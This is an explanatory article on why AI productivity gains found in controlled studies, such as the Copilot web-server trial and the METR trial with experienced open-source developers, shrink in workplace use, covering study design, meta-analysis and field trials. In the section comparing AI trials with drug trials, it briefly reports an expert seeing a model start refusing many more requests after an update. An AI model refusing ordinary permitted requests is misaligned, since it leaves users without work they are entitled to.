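# Why AI gains measured in controlled studies shrink in real use

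## What a controlled study of AI measures

Generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request, spread quickly through offices, schools and clinics after 2022, and researchers have since run many experiments on how much it helps. When researchers set the task and provide the tool, people with AI often finish much sooner, or produce better work, than people without it. When people use AI in their ordinary jobs or schooling, the benefit is often smaller, sometimes absent and occasionally negative. Employers and governments use both kinds of result to judge how AI will affect output and employment, so it matters why the results differ. They differ partly because of what an experiment can measure.

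### Trials, field studies and deployment

A programmer can write a program for the first time only once, either with AI or without it, so researchers compare groups. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the AI tool or, in some trials, which tasks a person may use it for. With enough people, the groups are similar in skill and motivation, so a difference in their results larger than chance would produce comes from the tool. Comparisons without random assignment can mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of early adopters who were already more skilled or more motivated than their colleagues and would look better with or without AI.

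In a controlled study, researchers fix the task, the tool and the conditions, and compare people with and without AI. A field study follows people through their ordinary work or schooling, and may or may not assign AI at random. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas's running review of the evidence, describes both kinds of field study. Cui and colleagues analysed randomized trials of an AI coding tool among nearly 5,000 developers doing their normal work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who already had it with agents still waiting.

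Deployment, meaning ordinary use outside any study, is a step further away. In many studies, participants are told to use the tool and taught how. Imas points out that workers elsewhere may get neither, and cites a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which only 36% of workers felt properly trained.

More realistic studies are harder to control, however. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. The longer and more lifelike a study is, the more chances people in the comparison group have to start using an AI tool on their own or to learn tricks from colleagues who have one. Short, tightly controlled studies largely avoid this problem but resemble real use less.

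### Two early experiments

According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted coding, the central early finding on programming is that AI made programmers 55% faster. The figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), for which Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers through the hiring platform Upwork in mid-2022. Each had to write the same small program in JavaScript, a basic HTTP server that reads a request for a web page and returns the page or the right error code. The study randomly assigned 45 of them to work with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, and 50 to work without it. Everyone could search the internet. Each participant's time was measured from receiving the starting files until the program passed 12 automatic tests, which participants could read in advance. Pay ranged from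 $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, or 55.8% less time. That is a speed uplift (the factor by which AI raises speed) of 2.26. Time saved and speed uplift are easy to confuse. In the trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, developers using AI completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. *Vibe Coding* describes this as roughly half of the 55.8% figure, but 55.8% less time per task would mean 126% more tasks in the same hours. The field result is therefore about a fifth of the earlier one, if a pull request is comparable to a small programming task at all.

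The 55.8% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%, so Copilot may have saved about a fifth of the time or nearly nine-tenths. A confidence interval is a range of effects compatible with the data; if researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The interval accounts for chance in who landed in which group, but not for how the result might change with a different task or different programmers. Researchers randomly assigned 95 people to the two groups, but the average times cover only the 70 who finished. Fifteen people in the comparison group and ten in the Copilot group did not finish, and nobody knows how long they would have taken.

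Peng and colleagues controlled many of the working conditions. The programmers worked alone from the same starting files on a new program, and a computer could check whether it was finished. They had no large existing codebase to understand and no colleague's approval to wait for. The researchers acknowledged that they did not measure code quality and warned that gains might differ on large collaborative projects. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a later randomized trial inside Google, estimated the time saved at about 21%.

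*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes that every result fit into one sentence naming the people, the task, the comparison and the period. For Copilot, that sentence would be roughly: among freelance programmers on Upwork in 2022 who finished the job, assignment to Copilot cut the time needed to write one toy web server by 55.8%, compared with programmers who had internet search. Claims about other people, tasks, comparisons or periods need more evidence.

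The other early landmark study, Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), tested writing. The researchers recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email, lasting 20 to 30 minutes. Between the tasks, the researchers told half of the participants to sign up for ChatGPT and allowed them to use it on the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had been given ChatGPT, and participants earned larger bonuses for higher grades.

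The comparison group spent 27 minutes on the second task. The ChatGPT group spent 11 minutes less, a drop of 40%, and the quality of its work was 18% higher. To put minutes and grades on one scale, researchers calculate an effect size by dividing each difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely an outcome varies from person to person. The SD for time was about 15 minutes, so the 11-minute difference is an effect size of 0.75 SD. The difference in grades was 0.45 SD. Effect sizes make different studies comparable, but they depend on how varied the participants are. If the participants' times had varied half as much, the same 11 minutes would be about 1.5 SD.

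These figures also measure the effect of assignment, which is averaged over everyone who was offered ChatGPT, whether or not they used it. About 80% of the group with the offer used it, but so did 10% to 20% of the comparison group, so the lottery changed the behaviour of only 60% to 70% of participants. Dividing 11 minutes by the midpoint, 0.65, gives a saving of about 17 minutes for those people, assuming that the offer made no difference to anybody else. This second figure, the effect of use, is the one an employee needs when deciding whether to open the program, while an employer deciding whether to buy it for the whole staff needs the effect of assignment.

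Even so, the employer could not use Noy and Zhang's number as it stood, because take-up at work was far below 80%. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the people who had received the offer, and 18% of the others, had used ChatGPT in their jobs during the past week. ChatGPT users rated its usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 in the experiment and 3.66 in their real jobs. A third of the non-users said it was not useful to them, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their particular customers or products.

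A short prompt could completely describe each task in Noy and Zhang's experiment, and a good answer required neither inside knowledge nor exact facts. ChatGPT could therefore do nearly all of the work, and participants let it do so. A third reported submitting its first output unchanged. Those who reported editing were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and spending more time after pasting did not lead to better grades. Noy and Zhang acknowledged all this and expected the direct effects in the real economy to be "somewhat lower".

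### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medicine has long distinguished between efficacy and effectiveness. Efficacy is the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness is the extent to which it does so under the usual circumstances of care. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, credits these terms to the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane.

The contraceptive pill shows how much results under correct use can differ from results in everyday use. Pills and similar hormonal methods prevent over 99% of pregnancies when people use them consistently and correctly, according to *Pathways to reproductive autonomy*. *Global Contraceptive Failure Rates* pools surveys from 15 countries, in which an estimated 6 to 9 of every 100 users of pills or condoms became pregnant within the first year. The figures come from different populations, so subtracting one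 from the other would not give a reliable measure of the gap. Still, the main reason for the gap is that pills and condoms work only if people have them available and use them properly.

Few trials test only efficacy or only effectiveness. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* treats the distinction as a matter of degree, which can vary from one feature of a trial to the next. Noy and Zhang's experiment mixes the two, since it used real professionals and fairly realistic tasks but unusually convenient prompts and incentives. The exercise article associates efficacy with the people who receive a treatment and effectiveness with the people who are offered it, so the natural measure of effectiveness is the effect of assignment to the treatment under ordinary conditions.

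A disappointing field result alone doesn't show whether the tool doesn't work or whether it works but people aren't using it as its makers intended. *Tempering implementation optimism* cites the researcher Brian Flay's view that a test of a treatment's effectiveness means little until the treatment has shown efficacy. Effectiveness can also exceed efficacy. *The Concept of Clinical Economics and its Relation with Effectiveness* allows that treatments may do better in practice than in trials, because doctors and patients choose them case by case. Similarly, a worker who uses AI only for the jobs it does well could gain more than an experiment on assigned tasks would suggest.

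Trials of AI differ from drug trials in three ways. A pill stays the same throughout a trial, but a model can change. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw a model start refusing many more requests after an update. There is also no convincing placebo for a chatbot, so participants know whether they are using AI, and their expectations may affect how they work. Finally, users get better at using AI, so a trial repeated six months later would involve a different population. According to Paskov and colleagues, such a trial measures the effect of one model on one task, for one population at one point in time.

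### From one task to a whole job

Suppose that the 55.8% is exactly right. It still describes one task, and a job contains many. A simple account of how the gain reaches the job multiplies three factors:

share of working time saved = share of work made up of such tasks × share of occasions on which the worker uses the tool × net time saved per use

"Net" means after subtracting the time spent writing prompts and checking and repairing the output. OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) apply the same structure to whole economies in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They multiply the gains from individual studies by the share of tasks that AI can speed up and by the share of firms that adopt it. They use 30% for the first factor, an average of the three most precise estimates, because they worry that controlled experiments over-represent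 the cases where AI works especially well.

Take a programmer with a 40-hour week who spends 30% of it, 12 hours, on tasks like the one in the Copilot experiment and uses the tool for half of them. Six hours of work shrink by 55.8%, which frees about 3.3 hours, or 8% of the week. The two shares are invented for illustration. Changing one value at a time shows which of them matter:

| Illustrative case | Share of work | Share of occasions | Net time saved per use | Working time saved |
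|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot experiment's saving | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.558 | 8% |
| The same, with the tool in use every time | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.558 | 17% |
| Google trial's saving | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 3% |
| AI does the task in no time at all | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 15% |

The last row shows that even instant completion saves only 15% of the week if the first two factors stay the same. A better model raises the total much further if it also widens the range of suitable tasks or leads people to use it more often.

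According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that people who use generative AI save about 5.4% of their working hours, or 1.4% of hours across the whole workforce. The 5.4% is of the same order as the programmer's 8%. This is only a rough check and does not confirm the invented shares, but it does show that AI can produce a large gain on a task and a small one on the job as a whole.

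The third factor is the saving on the occasions when people actually use the tool, while an experiment measures the saving on a task that the researchers picked. For example, AI might save the programmer 80% of the time on half of the suitable tasks and 32% on the other half, an average of 56%. Using it only on the first half would save 12% of the week, while a programmer confined to the second half by habit or company rules would save about 5%. The average effect and the rate of use are the same in both cases, so a forecaster who knows only those two numbers cannot tell which saving to expect.

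The formula also measures time but not quality, so a quick draft full of mistakes scores as well as a quick good one, unless the same worker has to fix it. It covers only the worker's own time, although finished code may then wait for a reviewer who has no more time than before. It also omits the value of new tasks. A programmer who uses AI to build something that nobody would otherwise have attempted saves no time, but may still have produced something useful.

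## How much smaller the effects are outside the laboratory

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) covers studies up to late 2025 that compared the time or output of programmers with and without generative AI. The average productivity gain was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two averages are not distinguishable from zero.

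The measured effect is about three-quarters smaller in companies than in the laboratory. The setting may not explain all of the difference, because the three groups of studies also differ in many other ways.

### How the averages work

Maier and colleagues selected 14 studies of productivity from 10,115 search records. Seven took place in laboratories, three in companies and four in open-source projects. Two studies contributed two effects each, for a total of 16.

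Some studies reported minutes, some counted commits (saved changes to code) and one counted lines of code. The researchers converted all these measures to effect sizes, with a small correction for studies with few participants. When a study reported several outcomes, they kept only one, preferring commits.

They then averaged the effects with a random-effects model, which allows AI to have a different true effect in each study. Each study gets this weight:

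weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

Here v is the study's sampling variance, which shrinks as the study grows, and τ² is the variance of the true effects across studies. Maier and colleagues estimated τ² at 0.22, which is large enough to make the weights nearly equal. If the weights depended only on v, a big trial with a standard error of 0.05 would count 36 times as much as a small one with a standard error of 0.30. With 0.22 added to both variances, it counts 1.4 times as much. A trial with thousands of developers therefore has little more influence on the average than a laboratory test with a few dozen.

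The average across all 16 effects was 0.33 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.58. That interval describes the mean of the studies and is a poor guide to what any one company would see. The true effects have an SD of about 0.47 around their mean (τ² = 0.22). If they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly −0.6 and 1.3, from a serious slowdown to a very large gain. Maier and colleagues attribute 99% of the variation in results to real differences between the studies rather than chance.

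The setting accounts for about 36% of those differences. The researchers also looked at the tool's interface, the programming language, the participants' experience, randomization and the type of comparison. None of these clearly mattered, though 16 effects are too few to rule much out.

### How firm the difference is

The company average is very imprecise. Its p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the true average were zero, is 0.448. Calculating back from that p-value gives a confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest loss to a gain nearly as large as the laboratory average. Maier and colleagues found that the three settings differ by more than chance would easily produce (p = 0.005), but that test covers all three together and does not show whether laboratories differ from companies.

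The near-zero figure for open-source projects averages positive and negative results. According to Imas's summary, Yeverechyahu and colleagues found 37% to 55% more commits in programming languages that GitHub Copilot supported early. In a trial by the research organisation METR, AI slowed experienced developers.

Study quality is a bigger problem. Maier and colleagues rated each effect for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result. The six effects at lower risk averaged 0.08 SD and the ten at higher risk 0.50 SD, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089). All seven laboratory effects are in the higher-risk group, so these data cannot show whether laboratory effects are larger because of the setting or because of weaker designs. In five of the seven, the same people worked both with and without AI, and what they learned on the first tasks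 may have helped them on the later ones.

Smaller studies also tended to find larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard check for missing studies found none, and Maier and colleagues suggest that the effects may simply vary. Laboratory studies are mostly small, so a real difference between settings would produce the same pattern. The overall average stays between 0.24 and 0.38 SD whichever study is left out. The two studies that affect the average most are both laboratory studies, and one tested beginners learning to program.

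### Differences in outcome and scale

All seven laboratory effects are on the time taken to finish a task. Of the nine effects from companies and open-source projects, seven are on the number of commits or lines of code, and only two are on time. Comparing the settings therefore also means comparing two kinds of outcome. Someone who finishes each task faster may still make no more commits in a week, for instance because they go home earlier or spend longer in meetings.

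Dividing by the SD also distorts the comparison, because developers' weekly output varies much more than time on a set task and is often zero. Before Microsoft's Copilot trial, which is in the pool, developers in the comparison group made 9.4 commits a week, with an SD of 14.9. If AI had doubled their commits, the effect would have been 9.4/14.9, or 0.63 SD. At Accenture, with 2.6 commits and an SD of 6.0, a doubling would have been 0.43 SD. Doubling output at either company would therefore look smaller than the average laboratory effect of 0.73 SD. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, where the comparison group took 27 minutes with an SD of about 15, working twice as fast would have been 0.9 SD.

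Part of the fall from 0.73 to 0.19 therefore comes from the arithmetic. Percentages allow a fairer comparison between settings, but the outcomes being compared still differ.

Maier and colleagues also point out that many studies did not control whether people used the AI. People with access to AI are usually less likely to use it at work than in a laboratory, which lowers any field result averaged over everyone with access.

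### Older and newer tools

Six of the 14 studies tested GitHub Copilot, mostly in versions built on GPT-3 or its offshoot Codex, which are several generations old by late 2026. Early Copilot completed the line or function a programmer was writing. The meta-analysis contains little evidence about tools that read a whole project, change its files, run the tests and try again until the task is done. According to *Vibe Coding*, such tools became practical only in 2024 and 2025.

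Maier and colleagues list the AI model used in nine of the 14 studies in this meta-analysis. Three of the four field studies used GPT-3, and the fourth used a newer Sonnet model. Three of the five laboratory studies used GPT-3 or Codex, and the other two used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The slightly older models in the field studies could therefore explain some of the gap. They are unlikely to explain most of it, because the two laboratory studies that raise the overall average most also used GPT-3 and Codex. Differences in model age matter more when comparing a laboratory result from 2026 with a workplace result from 2023. Some of the difference will then come from progress in AI, which may hide or exaggerate a gap between settings.

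Maier and colleagues also recalculated the average effect as they added each study in order of publication, and it did not rise as models improved. They take this as a hint that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity gains. The evidence for that is thin, because the mix of settings changed over the same years. All the studies up to 2023 were laboratory studies, while three of the four from 2025 were about open-source projects. Better tools could have raised the effect within each setting while the shift toward field studies lowered the average.

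### Three trials with developers at work

The largest randomized evidence on programmers in their normal jobs comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed trials that three companies ran to decide whether to adopt Copilot. Microsoft gave access to a random half of 1,746 developers in September 2022. Accenture gave access to a random 61% of 320 developers in July 2023, and added training and encouragement from managers. A large electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers to use Copilot, in random order over several weeks that autumn. After exclusions, 4,867 developers remained across the three trials.

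The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. It rose by 26% among developers who used Copilot because the trial gave them access, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was distinguishable from zero. Microsoft's estimate also has nearly two-thirds of the weight in the combined figure, and two of the six researchers worked there.

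The result is imprecise partly because few people used the tool at first. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. In April the company ended the trial early because the comparison group wanted Copilot too.

Being assigned access to Copilot had a far smaller effect. In their online appendix, Cui and colleagues estimate that it increased pull requests by 4.7% at Microsoft and Accenture during the months when the comparison groups had no access, with an interval from about −2% to 12%. Low take-up explains most of the gap between 4.7% and 26%. Take-up later rose to around 70% or more in both early-access groups, so 4.7% is probably too low an estimate for a company where Copilot has become routine.

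The same appendix describes a fourth trial, which Accenture abandoned in 2023 after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was a 39% fall in pull requests, but the standard error was 37 points and the records of who used the tool were incomplete. Including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%. The researchers also compared users' first three months with later months and found gains of about 32% in both periods, but the estimates were too uncertain to detect even a substantial rise or fall.

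More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the pull requests from developers with Copilot, and other signs of quality did not clearly change. At Accenture, developers with Copilot compiled their code far more often, but a smaller share of those attempts succeeded, which may reflect more trial and error.

### Two studies of customer service

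In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of a large software firm, an AI assistant suggested replies to support agents as they chatted with business customers about technical problems. Agents resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour, and the gain for less experienced agents was 30% to 35%, according to Imas. The effect appeared in the first month, grew a little in the second and then held steady through the end of the data. The main uncertainty is that the firm did not randomize who got the assistant first, so the estimate depends on early and late recipients having had similar productivity trends beforehand.

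*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week randomized trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in early 2024. It included 5,940 customer-service agents, all in their first year on the job. The company gave 2,895 of them an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access to the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1% shorter, with an interval from 0.1% to 2.1%. Average customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within three days with the same problem, about 38%, did not change.

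Agents used the suggestions in fewer than three chats in ten. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would cut the time to identify the problem by 28% and the length of the chat by 4%. The second figure is small because identifying the problem took only 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. An assistant that did this step instantly would shorten the chat by about 8%, unless it also sped up what came afterwards. This assistant did speed up the later part a little, since agents who used it also replied faster at the end of the conversation. Repeat contacts probably stayed the same because the AI did not change the company rules on what an agent may offer a customer.

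The average also combines gains and losses. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into five groups by their earlier customer ratings. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest group and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest, whose customers also came back slightly more often. The 0.81 figure may be too high, because people selected for having a bad month tend to do better the next month with or without AI. Ratings in the lowest group with access rose by 0.80 points between the two periods, about the same as the estimated effect, so the estimate makes almost no allowance for this rebound.

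Newer tools don't always bring larger gains. The software firm began introducing an early GPT-based assistant in late 2020, and the newer model Alibaba tested in 2024 had a much smaller effect on speed. The software firm's agents handled long technical conversations in which a good suggestion could save a lot of searching, while Alibaba's agents handled several short, standardised conversations at a time.

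### Online sales

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomized experiments run on a large international shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. Five of them measured sales. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Where the platform added AI | What the comparison group got | Change in sales | 95% confidence interval |
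|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Automatic message that no service was available | +16.3% | 5% to 28% |
| Translating and refining search queries | Basic translation | +2.9% | 0.1% to 5.7% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, or none | +2.1% | 0.4% to 3.8% |
| Messages sent to phones | About 2,000 standard messages written by staff | +1.6% | −5% to 8% |
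| Titles of Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% | −12% to 3% |

The same technical team built all of these applications, and Fang and colleagues attribute most of the variation in results to what the AI replaced. The chatbot did best because it replaced nothing. In another experiment, it performed about as well as human staff. Customers who got the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than customers served only by humans, although that estimate is less certain. A field experiment can therefore show a large gain because the existing service was poor, a condition that laboratory studies rarely reproduce.

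Only about 40% of the customers assigned to AI-written phone messages received them, which dilutes the estimated effect of the messages. Managers chose the applications they considered most promising, so the results are weak evidence about typical uses of AI in retail. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two were consultants to it.

Fang and colleagues warn against comparing a rise in sales with a rise in working speed. A 2% gain in sales across a huge platform can be worth more than a 50% gain in speed on one small task. The experiments show that randomized trials in real businesses can find clear benefits, and that one company can get very different results from similar technology within a year.

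### How much of the gap is a real fall

The best test would give the same tool to similar people, first on a set task and then in their ordinary jobs, and measure both in the same way. None of these studies did that. The nearest substitute is to compare randomized trials with programmers by converting their results to percentage increases in output. The 55.8% time saving that Peng and colleagues found is equivalent to 126% more tasks per hour, and the 21% saving in the Google trial is equivalent to 27% more. Cui and colleagues found 26% more pull requests per week among people who used the tool.

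The gain falls most between the first trial and the second, even though programmers were given a set task in both. Peng and colleagues asked freelancers to write a toy web server from scratch, while Google gave its own engineers a task meant to resemble their real work. (Maier and colleagues count the Google trial among the company studies, although its researchers set the task.) The gain does not seem to be any smaller in ordinary work than on that realistic task. Three trials with different tools and wide margins of error are not enough to settle the matter, but they suggest that much of the apparent gap between laboratory and workplace comes from researchers' choice of tasks and participants. *Vibe Coding* offers a related conjecture, that gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on large, mature projects, though no study in that review was designed to test it.

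The comparison shows that the largest laboratory figures poorly predict gains in the workplace. In the field experiments that found faster work or higher output, the average gains ranged from about 1% to about 26%, and the lower figures usually came from counting everyone with access to the tool, whether or not they used it. The comparison does not provide a fixed ratio for converting laboratory results into workplace gains. Multiplying a laboratory result by 0.26, the ratio of 0.19 to 0.73, would treat differences in outcome, scale, take-up and study quality as if they were all a loss of benefit.

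## Which tasks and which workers are tested

AI models do some tasks well and others badly, and the boundary does not follow what people find easy or hard. An average gain on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to the gain on another set, even when the same people do both.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues showed this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group and randomly gave some of them GPT-4, the leading model at the time. Some consultants did 18 small tasks within GPT-4's abilities, all about inventing and launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster and wrote answers that graders rated about 40% higher. Other consultants got a business case that the researchers had chosen because it was outside GPT-4's abilities. They had to recommend which of a company's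 brands to invest in, and finding the right answer required combining a spreadsheet with details from interview notes. About 84% of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

The consultants could have ignored GPT-4's answer and done as well as the comparison group, so the loss came largely from trusting the model on a task that did not suit it. Over a whole job, the gain depends on how often such tasks come up and whether the worker can recognise them. Gains also differ between workers. On the suitable tasks, consultants who scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%.

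### Experienced developers in familiar code

The earlier programming trials either set artificial tasks or counted outputs such as pull requests, which can rise when developers split the same work into more pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid both problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. On average, the developers had five years of experience with their project and had made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

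Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then randomly decided, usually by a simulated coin flip, whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They could use search engines even when AI was not allowed. Developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer requested.

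Because chance assigned tasks rather than people, each developer worked under both conditions, and differences in skill between developers largely cancelled out. Tasks still varied greatly in length, however, and nobody did the same one twice. The researchers used the forecasts to allow for this:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. The forecast adjusts for how big the task looked before the coin flip, and b is the remaining difference between tasks with and without AI. The percentage change in time is e^b − 1.

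Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, which corresponds to a b of about 0.17 and a speed uplift of 0.84. The simple averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be forecast to take longer, and the formula corrects for that. METR (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The calculation treats the 246 tasks as independent although they came from only 16 people, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty about other developers.

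Almost nobody had expected this:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting the result | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| The developers, before each task | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The outside experts knew the study's design and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. The most pessimistic machine learning expert predicted no change.

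### Why AI slowed them down

Developers who can ignore AI should not lose time by having it available, unless they misjudge when it helps or like using it for other reasons. The developers in the study clearly misjudged when it helped, and some may also have preferred working with it. One said that AI-assisted work "felt like less effort", although others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

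Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not decide about the other ten. The five were the developers' excessive optimism, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the models lacked.

For the later tasks, developers rated their own expertise before starting. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and on tasks that required little reference material. One developer, using an unfamiliar feature of the version-control program Git, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code, believed "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". In agent mode, Cursor edits files and runs commands itself. Maintainers also knew things that nobody had written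 down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older versions.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor's AI generated, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and starting again by hand. In the screen recordings that the researchers analysed, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking for information. But they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it, in addition to the time they spent writing prompts.

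In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, Becker and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a change but typically left out documentation, tests or formatting that the maintainers required. Such a change could count as finished in an experiment that only checked whether the code ran correctly, like the web-server trial by Peng and colleagues.

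The evidence for these explanations is much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself. It comes from interviews and from small subsets of the 246 tasks, and the researchers call it speculative.

### Objections to the trial

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, suspected that the trial had tested people who were just starting to learn a difficult skill. Of the 16 developers, 56% had never used Cursor. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that some earlier studies had found gains among developers with no more experience of their tools, so inexperience alone does not explain why this result differed. More than 90% of the participants had reasonable experience of prompting language models, and outside experts who had information about the developers' experience still predicted large time savings. Rush also saw a problem with testing very experienced users. If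 they have become worse at working without AI, the measured benefit will be larger even though they are no faster with it.

Within the trial, the slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. At first, the researchers knew of only one developer with more than 50 hours of experience, and AI made that person about 25% faster. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) cites a footnote, added after publication, about a second developer who had under-reported more than 100 hours of earlier use. AI slowed that developer, and including them moved the estimate for the experienced group to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show what long practice does, and studies that follow users for longer are better evidence.

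The developers timed themselves and knew which tasks allowed AI, so their reports could have been biased. But on tasks that also had screen recordings, the two measures gave similar results, with a slowdown of 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' own reports. Unfinished tasks do not seem to explain the slowdown either, since developers who completed everything they had committed to were still 21% slower with AI.

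Hourly pay gave the developers no financial reason to hurry. That would not bias the comparison if they worked at the same relaxed pace with and without AI, but waiting for AI's answers may have made it easier to get distracted. Developers spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle when they could use AI. The researchers avoided paying per task because it might have encouraged people to split tasks or cut corners. Several developers also said that taking part had led them to use AI more than was useful, but results for those who had experimented with it or used it as much as possible did not clearly differ from the others' results.

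The developers may have taken longer with AI because they did more work. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time when they could use AI, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16) and longer code is not necessarily better. Developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed less than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Still, the trial did not measure the value of any additional features or tests.

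The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large saving than for a slowdown. The most favourable end of the confidence interval is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made, but only two points from no effect. The setting was also narrow. Becker and colleagues consider the result compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they expected that better models might speed up the same developers on the same projects. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, so the models used are several generations old by late 2026.

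### Perceived and measured speed

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the average developer in the METR trial believed that AI cut the time to 80 minutes, when it actually raised it to 119. The developers misjudged this average effect, but they judged their work reasonably well in general. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, where 1 is a perfect match. They also had some idea of where AI would help, because it did not slow them on the tasks for which they had predicted savings of a third or more.

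Developers can easily misjudge how much time AI has saved them because they have to guess how long the same task would have taken without it. Prompting may also feel faster than writing code if it takes less effort.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used only about five. Results based on developers' opinions were mostly positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative ones. The opinions and the measurements often come from different studies, so unlike the METR trial, the review cannot show that the same people misjudged their own speed.

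The distinction matters because so much of the evidence is opinion. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, cites a review in which productivity was measured mainly by surveys of developer satisfaction. The estimate that users of generative AI save 5.4% of their working hours also comes from a survey. Subtracting the 39-point gap between belief and measurement in the METR trial would not correct such figures, because that gap comes from 16 people in one unusual setting. Satisfaction surveys are still useful, since developers may reasonably value less tiring work, but surveys alone cannot establish how much time AI saves.

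### The second experiment

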